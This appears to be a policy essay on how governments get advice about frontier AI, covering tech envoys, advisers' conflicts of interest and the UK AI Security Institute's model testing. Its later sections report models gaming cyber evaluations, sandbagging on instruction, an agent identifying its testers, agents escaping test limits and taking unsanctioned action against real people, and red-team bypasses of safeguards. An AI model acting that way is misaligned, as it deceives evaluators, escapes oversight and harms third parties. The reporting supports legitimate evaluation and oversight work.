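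France has had an ambassador for digital affairs, based in Paris, since 2017. Henri Verdier took over in 2018 and met the Danish parliamentary committee in April 2024. He had founded technology companies and run the French state's digital services, so he knew from experience how such systems go wrong. That knowledge is valuable in an adviser, but his post had no more right than the Danish one to inspect an unreleased model.

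Other hubs matter too. Alongside its survey of tech diplomacy in the Bay Area, Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, included Bengaluru, Barcelona, Beijing and Geneva (Diplo, 2023). But frontier labs are far more geographically concentrated than the technology industry as a whole, so an envoy focused mainly on AI still has good reason to be in or near San Francisco.

### Whether envoys raise the companies' standing

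Supporters of techplomacy argue that it helps small states get technology companies to listen to them. Klynge and two colleagues made the case for it in *The Hague Journal of Diplomacy* in 2020, arguing that foreign ministries had to adapt to the power of these companies. They were describing their own project, but Denmark has since gained some influence from it. All 27 EU members backed Denmark's plan for a common digital diplomacy, and more than 30 countries attend the yearly Silicon Valley retreat that Denmark runs with Australia. Companies that might ignore a country of six million people have reason to attend a meeting with so many governments.

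These are successes in organising governments. The ministry also cites better exchange of information with companies about cyber threats and disinformation in its 2024 list of results, but it does not name a product that a company changed because Denmark asked. Digital Watch's *Tech Diplomacy* reports that speakers at the launch of a book on the subject suggested that smaller countries take a more focused approach and avoid the cost of an office in Silicon Valley.

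Critics object to the rank of ambassador because it suggests that companies and states are equals. A government negotiates with another state because it cannot give it orders, but it can tax a company, fine it or ban its product. Some in the industry have encouraged the idea of equality. In February 2017 Brad Smith, who later became Klynge's boss, called on technology companies to become a "trusted and neutral digital Switzerland". The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the largest firms already exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space. The international relations scholar Stephen Walt replied in *Foreign Policy* that states were still more powerful.

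The critics seem right to object to the title "ambassador", but less so to the contact with companies. Tax inspectors visit companies all the time without treating them as countries. The title does more harm with AI than with most products, because diplomats expect their hosts to keep secrets. Officials who think of a lab as something like a foreign power see its unpublished test results as state secrets, to be learned through good relations, whereas a regulator would see them as safety records and ask why the law does not require the lab to hand them over.

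Good relations are often what a government needs to get political news, though. When the White House asked labs in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain's AISI, the first people outside government to know were probably the companies' policy staff. A diplomat who regularly had lunch with them might have heard before AISI's testers did, and could have told ministers that the White House was the source of the problem.

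## Personal advisers to leaders: Matt Clifford, Downing Street and Anthropic

Personal advisers have the most direct access to a leader. An adviser in Downing Street can raise a point with the prime minister between meetings, whereas a Danish diplomat's cable goes through a foreign ministry first. Leaders choose these advisers themselves, often from outside government and without an open competition. The advisers usually have a few borrowed officials and no duties set by law.

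Matt Clifford advised two British prime ministers from different parties and joined Anthropic in September 2026. Keir Starmer's government made him AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, told an MP that the post was an unpaid direct appointment and that Clifford would report to Starmer and the technology secretary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). Besides advising Starmer about leading AI companies, he would have an "ambassadorial role" that included dealing with them (Government Technology's *Matt Clifford appointed AI Opportunities Adviser*).

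### From start-ups to Downing Street

Clifford is an investor, not an AI researcher. He co-founded Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start technology companies and invests in them. In July 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

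In 2023 Clifford advised Rishi Sunak on setting up the taskforce that became AISI. From August to November he was one of Sunak's two representatives preparing the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He described the results to MPs the week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and agreed to produce a joint report on the science. Nine companies had also agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Clifford acknowledged that the testing agreement was not binding and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow."

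When an MP asked Clifford why he wasn't going to work for the new institute, he said, "I have patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders." But he joined its advisory board, and within days of Labour winning the July 2024 election, the new government commissioned him to write a national plan for AI. He took the adviser's post when the plan came out. He left at the end of July 2025, halfway through a one-year term, to spend more time with his family, as TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) reported.

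### His forecasts

Clifford said more in public about future capabilities than most government advisers, so it is possible to check some of it.

| Date | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Models in two years' time could enable cyber or biological attacks that kill many people | In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons; automated attack-writing jumped in April 2026 |
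| November 2023 | In 2024, companies would release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4 | The jump of 2024 came mainly from reasoning models; OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 |
| January 2025 | Agents that plan and act would arrive "very soon" | By the end of 2025 agents could do about half a day's programming |
| January 2025 | On recent trends, AI would be a dominant factor in the economy and national security by 2029 | Not yet due |

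In his best-known remarks, from June 2023, Clifford told TalkTV that people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or launch large cyber attacks, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He added that the models he expected in two years could threaten many lives, though not everyone's. Some headlines presented this as a warning that AI itself might kill people within two years, but he said they did not reflect his views (IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*). He also put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at "not zero", which Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* printed as "zero".

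Clifford's forecast nearly passes the test for anticipation. He named two abilities and a date while advising the prime minister, but he gave no probability, and a claim that something "could" happen is hard to prove wrong. His timing on biology was good if one accepts Anthropic's and OpenAI's precautions as evidence, though these show only that the companies could no longer rule the danger out, not that a model had made an attack possible. On hacking, he was less than a year early if one counts from Mythos.

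Clifford's description of what AI could do in 2023 was less reliable than his forecast. In a June interview he said people could use it for these attacks "today", but in November he told MPs that the risk from current models was "relatively low".

The November forecast was more specific but less accurate. Clifford expected much bigger models by the following summer, citing "industry observers" for the timing and a rumour for the cost of GPT-4. He did not mention reasoning models, but he told the committee that neither governments nor the companies could know what a new model would do until somebody had built it. If that is right, a government needs people who can test a model as soon as it exists, and Clifford had helped set up a body to do this.

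The heads of three frontier labs had warned Sunak about national security less than two weeks before the TalkTV interview, so the prime minister was hearing much the same thing from his adviser as from the industry. But Clifford did not take the companies' word on safety. He told MPs that the labs lacked the knowledge to test for the most serious security threats, and that commercial pressure would push OpenAI to release its next model early. When asked whether the companies understood the risk of bias, he said they took their legal responsibilities seriously, "or at least that is what they tell us."

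### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Clifford's formal appointment as reviewer lasted six weeks, from 22 July to 3 September 2024. The government published his *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) on 13 January 2025, along with its reply. Its 50 recommendations included at least 20 times more public computing power for AI research by 2030, special zones where companies could build data centres faster, more use of AI in public services, and a new unit to give Britain a stake in frontier AI.

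Starmer said the government would take forward all 50 recommendations (Lynch, *AI action plan*, 2025). But in its detailed *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology agreed to 47, partly agreed to two, and answered one with a consultation. The two it partly agreed to were a set of British cultural material for training AI and easier visas for graduates of top AI universities abroad. The consultation was on changing copyright law to help AI developers use other people's work, a change Patrick Vallance had also sought in 2023.

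A year later the government counted 38 of the 50 recommendations as done. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its *AI report card update* (2026), counted only half of those on regulation as done and called the overall result "a solid C". Li objected in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that the government should have been looking for economic gains instead of measuring activity. In its reply to Clifford, the department had also promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models and said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing, but AISI still can't compel a company to hand over a model.

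Few individual advisers get this much of their advice adopted, but Clifford was recommending what Starmer already wanted to do. Sunak had asked him about the dangers of AI, which led to a safety summit. When Starmer asked him about growth, Clifford gave him a plan whose first principle was to be "on the side of innovators". He may have been sincere both times, since someone can believe that AI is dangerous and also that Britain should build more of it.

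Two of the recommendations concerned how government learns about AI, and the government agreed to both. Clifford wanted a central team to track what the technology could do, and "two-way partnerships" in which officials would meet AI companies' product teams and hear about upcoming releases. The meetings could give ministers notice of a jump in capabilities months before any published test. But the companies would choose which releases to mention and how to describe them, so the plan depended on the central team knowing enough to question what it was told.

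### His investments

The public could not see Clifford's declaration of interests during the six weeks of the review. The government published it on 10 October 2024, after a freedom of information request, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024). That was five weeks after his appointment as reviewer ended, but three months before the plan came out.

The later version of *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists direct stakes in about 40 companies. Many are AI firms, but Anthropic is not among them. The 15 conditions Clifford accepted as Starmer's adviser barred him from making new investments in AI and from taking part in decisions on public contracts, and required him to try to sell his shares in Faculty, Marc Warner's company. He sold them, just as AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth,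 had sold his shares in Anthropic.

Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that the register omitted Clifford's position on the advisory board of an AI investment fund. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and advised on no AI company. Democracy for Sale later obtained a fuller list and counted interests in almost 500 technology firms (*Revealed*). Hundreds of small stakes are normal for an early-stage investor, but they make recusal difficult because almost any national AI policy will help some of the companies.

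Officials had designed the 15 conditions with an investor in mind. Some restrictions on investments by Clifford's firm continued for ten weeks after he left, and he had to keep government information confidential, but no condition covered a later job at an AI company.

### The job at Anthropic

The dates of the 2026 conflict come mainly from a letter that the science minister, McDonald (2026), sent to the Commons science committee on 18 September:

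- **31 July:** officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA.
- **August:** the department's acting top civil servant agreed safeguards with him.
- **2 September:** Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public.
- **6 September:** he decided to resign from ARIA.
- **6 November:** the end of the transition period, during which he would stay on as chair while ministers looked for a successor.

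Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He said that decisions about AI "shouldn't be made by any one actor" and that Anthropic took this seriously, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. In 2023 he had told MPs that it was not his job to speak for the AI companies. His new job was to speak for one of them to governments, much as Casper Klynge did after leaving Denmark's tech embassy for Microsoft.

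The August safeguards required Clifford to stay out of ARIA decisions that could benefit Anthropic and barred him from using what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage. Anthropic added that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercial information, and whether any conflict could be too serious to manage by recusal. Her point about information was strong because ARIA's chair can learn what promising British companies are working on before this is public, and would still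 know it after sitting out certain votes. Anthropic might want to compete with those companies or buy them.

Three days later Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, sent six more questions in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He wanted the government to publish its assessments and asked whether it would review its rules on moves from senior policy roles to large technology companies.

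By then Clifford had announced his resignation, saying he did not want his new job to become "a distraction". *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign, according to *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026). Both accounts may be accurate, since public criticism can make a post untenable without anyone asking the holder to resign.

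McDonald told the committee that he was confident in the safeguards for the transition. Clifford had to stay out of decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they might help Anthropic disproportionately. ARIA could not agree to any partnership with the company, and Clifford could not use his position as chair to help the company's fundraising or public profile. He was still banned from using ARIA's information for Anthropic, and he had to report any public position the company took that might conflict with his duties. ARIA would tell the department every fortnight how it had applied the rules.

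These rules look stricter than the August ones, at least as McDonald described them, but they covered two months and the earlier set had no end date. They also relied heavily on Clifford to notice his own conflicts. McDonald said officials would look at ways to strengthen how the new department handles such cases. He did not publish the original assessment or answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve.

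### What would show that the advice was slanted

Clifford's job at Anthropic does not show that he slanted his advice to Sunak or Starmer. Anthropic announced the hire 13 months after he left Downing Street, and it had good reasons to want someone with his contacts regardless of his advice in office. Much of his plan did not obviously serve Anthropic. He wanted Britain to have "national champions" at the frontier, which would have meant public support for Anthropic's competitors.

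More evidence could change that judgment, most importantly the date on which he and Anthropic first discussed a job. Talks before August 2025 would mean that he had been advising Starmer on an industry while hoping to join it. Drafts of the plan would show whether he changed any recommendation after hearing from a company, and his meeting records would show whether he met Anthropic more often than its rivals. The government signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, a month after he became adviser, so records of who proposed it would also help. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July, which is evidence against favouritism towards Anthropic but not against closeness to frontier labs in general.

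One passage in the plan could support either reading. Clifford wrote that a top priority for any law on frontier models should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. The labs would welcome such a law because collaboration leaves them free to refuse. AISI's testers also had reason to want one, because they relied on the labs' goodwill.

Formal advice on later jobs would at least have produced a public record. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, applied to a watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, before he joined Anthropic in 2025. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) set out the risks it had weighed, including the information and influence he might offer the company. Sunak himself became a paid adviser to Anthropic that autumn. With Clifford's move, three people at the centre of Britain's AI policy in 2023 had gone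 on to work for Anthropic.

### David Sacks in Washington

Donald Trump chose David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks was a "special government employee", a category for people who work for the US government for no more than 130 days a year and may keep an outside job. He remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

American law was stricter than Clifford's conditions in one respect. It is a crime for a federal employee to work on a matter that affects their own finances, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. He and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments before the first waiver. The White House justified both waivers by arguing that his remaining investments were too small a share of his wealth to be likely to affect his work.

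Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Sacks was guiding national crypto policy while helping to lead a firm that invested in crypto, and she and other Democrats later asked whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he or his firm still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings listed many of these companies as ordinary software or hardware businesses. Sacks dismissed the article as a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI holdings to sell, and that the job had cost him money.

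The Times did not show that Sacks had changed any policy to suit an investment. He had favoured light regulation before he entered government, so his views may explain his investments as well as the other way round. But a waiver only makes it legal for an adviser to work despite a conflict of interest. Trump still had to judge how far to discount what Sacks told him about the industry.

Sacks was more sceptical than Clifford about AI capabilities. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models were converging in performance and none was improving itself and leaving the rest behind. He was right that several labs would stay close to the front. But he did not forecast what their models would be able to do, and Mythos arrived eight months later. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, probably in large part because AI was helping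 with the research, makes self-improvement harder to dismiss.

Sacks is no longer the president's AI adviser, but as co-chair of PCAST he will help lead its report on advanced AI. He has accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win favourable rules.

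## The UK AI Security Institute: advice from testing models directly

AISI, the testing body that Matt Clifford helped set up, can often answer a minister's question about an unreleased model by running an experiment. Chief scientific advisers, council members and diplomats are not equipped to do that.

### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The Star traces the institute to Rishi Sunak's 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On that account, the government created its main check on frontier labs partly because three of them warned it about AI. But Sunak later said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework."

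When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, the science department had one AI researcher, he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Within a year he had more than 30 researchers, plans for a San Francisco office, and an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Ministers turned the Taskforce into an institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which comes close to asking it to anticipate jumps in capability. The department also decided that AISI would not be a regulator, declare any model safe or be responsible for release decisions. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

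AISI's original remit gave equal weight to social harms such as biased decisions and damage to democracy. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the Commons science committee that the name AI Security Institute better reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. AISI still studies some wider effects, including how chatbots change people's political opinions, but ministers have made clear that they most want to hear about security risks.

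In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved AISI from the science department into his own office. Its findings now reach him more directly, but the institute also works more closely with a leader who has policies to promote.

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff. It also has priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Hogarth is still the chair, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the directors. De Zoete had replaced an interim director from GCHQ by September 2026. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, is the new vice-chair and also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet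 Office.

### One evaluation, step by step

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic gave AISI a version of the model before releasing it to anyone else in Britain. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

AISI already had suitable tasks, including capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI grades these by how much experience a person would need, from beginner level to more than ten years of experience. But each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI also built mock company networks, called cyber ranges. In one of them, The Last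 Ones, the attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it.

The testers told Mythos to attack, gave it access to the network and let it work alone. They limited it to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at the harder challenges and 100 million on each attempt at the range. A model may succeed once and then fail at the same task, so AISI ran the challenges about five times each and the range ten times.

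AISI reported that Mythos succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to take over the whole network in The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed at Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI could not tell how well it could attack the equipment itself.

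AISI compares models with people because a score such as "22 steps out of 32" is of little use to a minister. It estimated that The Last Ones would take human experts 20 hours. It has timed experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. These estimates could be too high or too low, but they let an official compare a model's work with that of a skilled employee.

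AISI tells companies about the problems it finds. Xander Davies, who leads its team of simulated attackers, said in a New York Times article carried by The Star that companies try to fix the faults and then report back. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. AISI also briefs the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the security agencies, and gives some findings only to them. A minister said in evidence to Parliament that AISI also often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

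AISI published its Mythos results on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Two days later, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. In *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the trade publication Computing linked their letter to AISI's findings.

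AISI did this early detection well, though it left hospitals and water companies little time to improve their defences. Anthropic had an interest in people thinking Mythos was formidable, and within a week ministers had a second opinion from AISI, which had designed its own tests. AISI also acknowledged that it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, because the mock networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Epoch AI later reached a similarly mixed view from a wider range of evidence.

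### What AISI knew before Mythos

Hogarth came close to anticipating AI agents. In the *Fourth progress report* of May 2024, whose readers included ministers, he raised the "possibility" that the next models would make capable agents practical. He thought agents might help criminals act in the real world, whereas earlier models had mostly supplied information. He wrote that large improvements could come and that AISI was uncertain what abilities there would be by the end of 2025. By that time, agents could do half a day's programming unaided. Hogarth had identified the right ability and the right period, but he gave no probability and did not commit himself to a date. His warning led AISI to start building tests for agents.

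There is less evidence on reasoning models, the other jump of that period. AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before deployment and published the results on 18 December 2024, according to AISI's list of publications. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September, so the public learned nothing early from these tests, though ministers may have learned something.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its broadest account of AI progress, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report combines results from more than 30 models that staff had tested since November 2023. They usually ran each task ten times per model.

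| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above them in 2025 |
| Simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
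| Time an expert needed to get past a leading model's safeguards on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

AISI wrote more than 280 difficult biology questions, and human experts scored only 38% on them, so a model 60% better than the experts scored about 61%. AISI also tested whether AI helps amateurs do things they couldn't do with a search engine, which is closer to what ministers worry about. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval: 2.8 to 7.9). A workable plan is still some way from a successful experiment, but AISI also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

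The safeguards improved, but AISI still found a way around them in every system it tested. It saw little sign that more capable models were harder to trick. A model's resistance depended mainly on how much work the company had put into protecting it. This is useful to a minister because it means companies can make models safer if they choose to spend the money.

The most important cyber security result was that models could complete increasingly long tasks. In early 2023 they could manage tasks that took a human expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they could manage tasks that took over an hour. AISI estimated that this length was doubling at least every eight months. It cautioned that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* "should not be read as a forecast", and noted that models still struggled with multi-stage attacks. Less than four months later, Mythos completed all 32 steps of The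 Last Ones.

An official who ignored that advice and extended the trend would have expected models to manage tasks of about two and a half hours by April 2026. By May, Mythos was completing all six of AISI's tasks that took experts eight hours or more, every time. Publishing the trend was valuable, and its direction was right, but it neither predicted Mythos's performance nor picked it up early. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said AISI let government understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is a fair description of AISI's work, though understanding systems as they evolve is less than forecasting them.

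AISI had better information within two months. In February 2026 its staff estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly twice the rate they had calculated in November. AISI did not publish the estimate until May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), after Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded the trend.

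The method resembles METR's time horizon, but AISI requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare new models with old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The trend did not depend on any single model, since removing any one left the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

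The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. Without it, they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Even with it, Mythos and GPT-5.5 scored almost perfectly on the longest tasks, so AISI could tell that they had beaten the trend but not by how much.

Mythos also improved after AISI reported on it. Anthropic sent a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A minister who had read the April results would have had an outdated picture of the model within weeks, even though its name had not changed.

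The February estimate could have served as advance warning only to people who saw it before Mythos. If AISI gave it to ministers that month, they had a specific warning, two months before Mythos, that models' hacking ability was improving faster. That would have justified bringing forward work on patching critical systems, though AISI described the curve as a fit to past results, not a prediction. There is no public record of such a briefing. Everyone else learned of the finding too late for it to warn them about Mythos, but it was still a good reason to expect more models like it.

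In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to MPs on 7 September, Narayan (2026) cited the finding as evidence that frontier AI was advancing rapidly. He rounded the doubling time to five months and added that the newest models had substantially exceeded the trend. He did not mention the token limit, or that the tasks covered only some of the skills a real attacker needs. He also listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to help government respond to incidents involving AI agents. The statement does not show that AISI's finding led to the funding, but it does show a minister using AISI's measurements to explain why government had to act.

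In AISI's November letter to Burnham, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times reported. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This was a clear warning to the person best able to act on it, but it was far less exact than AISI's measurements of models. It gave no date or probability, so nobody will be able to say in 2028 whether it was right.

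### The access dispute of September 2026

Narayan said in his statement that AISI's purpose includes working with developers before they release models. Two days later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1. Some in Britain feared that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier AI. In the Commons, Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Burnham about the withheld model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

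Anthropic said it was offering the model only to certain American organisations and working with the US government to extend access. A fuller explanation came on 24 September, two days after Burnham met Donald Trump in New York, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1.

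The White House wanted to secure American systems before more people had access to a model that might be used to attack them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That was a reasonable argument, but AISI is a small team of testers in an allied government, and it had already handled earlier versions of Mythos. It might well have found weaknesses that the Americans missed.

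On 12 October, the government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all, the same day Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for this, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and company leaders together. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked if the deal would last, he warned that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how permanent anything was (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

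AISI was without Mythos 5.1 for at least a month, because Anthropic had already declined to submit it by 9 September. The dispute is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which fits a count from 25 September, when a British official confirmed the American request. AISI could still work on models it already had. On 28 September it published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

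If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by only about 16% in a month. A month's delay would therefore usually matter little to ministers, unless capabilities jumped during that time. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the institute for a month in April, ministers would have written to business leaders based on the company's own claims, or waited until May.

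Delay also uses up some of the time before similar abilities become available to everyone. In July the AI Security Institute reported that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released during most of 2025, so a month's delay now uses up a larger share of it.

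The dispute showed that AISI needs the cooperation of both the company and its home government. Anthropic had given AISI early access to earlier models and appears to have wanted to continue, but this did not help once the US government objected. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the US government had already stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and in June a member of the House of Lords had raised an American order to the company.

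### Powers, training and unpublished results

The most common criticism of AISI is that companies can refuse to work with it. In May 2026 an MP told the Commons that voluntary commitments were not enough, given warnings that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The minister replied that other rules already covered AI where people used it, and that a new law let government regulate more chatbots (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from the previous month, also defended regulating AI at the point of use and described AISI's role as building an evidence base for government.

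That reply works well for a British hospital using AI to read scans, because a regulator can inspect the hospital. It works less well for a model like Mythos, because a company may use such a model for months before releasing it, and a criminal who obtains a similar one won't comply with British regulation.

Pressure for something stronger grew over the summer, after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the case with Narayan on 4 September. By 23 September Narayan (2026) had told another committee's chair that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. He did not promise to legislate, but this answer was more open than the one he gave in April.

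A legal right to test models would help AISI with a reluctant company. It would help less if the White House objected, because an American company facing contradictory orders from London and Washington would probably obey Washington. Even so, ministers would have entered the September talks with a legal claim to access rather than relying on goodwill. But labs might stop volunteering anything beyond what the law required. That would hurt AISI's testers, who rely on company staff to explain how unfamiliar models work.

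Critics also object that AISI cannot see how companies make their models, though AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details. AISI does see some of what happens inside frontier AI companies, because it has tested the systems they use to monitor their models in-house, and it published early lessons from that work in July 2026. But it has published nothing comparable to METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal records, and an institute that sees only finished or nearly finished models will usually be limited to early detection.

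The third complaint is secrecy. AISI shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It says it withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse, which is sensible because a good test of whether AI can help someone make a weapon may contain some of the instructions for making one. It also publishes a great deal, including its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use to run similar evaluations.

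But the explanation does not cover everything. Businesses deciding how much to spend on security that spring could have used the 4.7-month doubling time, which would not have helped a hacker. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also left out the names of most of the models in its charts. AISI said it wanted to show broad trends, not compare developers. The report said that basic, widely available tricks worked on some recent systems while others resisted attack for hours, but it did not identify the systems, which a school or hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know. AISI had good reason to be tactful, since it relied on all of those companies for access to their next models.

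MPs have had trouble getting answers too. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and AISI had only confirmed one that week. The period was busy, with a new prime minister and a change of department, but a body that advises ministers partly in private should not keep Parliament waiting almost two months.

The tests are getting harder to run and interpret. In July 2026 AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate what a model can do without cheating. Models can also underperform on purpose when told to, although by December 2025 AISI had not caught one doing so unprompted. In one experiment, an AI agent inside a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member. During one of its cyber evaluations in 2026, AISI discovered that AI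 agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It halted the work, investigated and published its findings.

AISI depends less on industry for its understanding of AI than any of the advisers before it, even though many of its staff come from the labs, it has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it tests only what companies give it. It writes its own tasks, pays its own experts to attempt them and publishes results that companies would rather not see, such as the September finding about GPT-6 Astra. This work gives it evidence to show ministers when it agrees with a lab that a model is dangerous.

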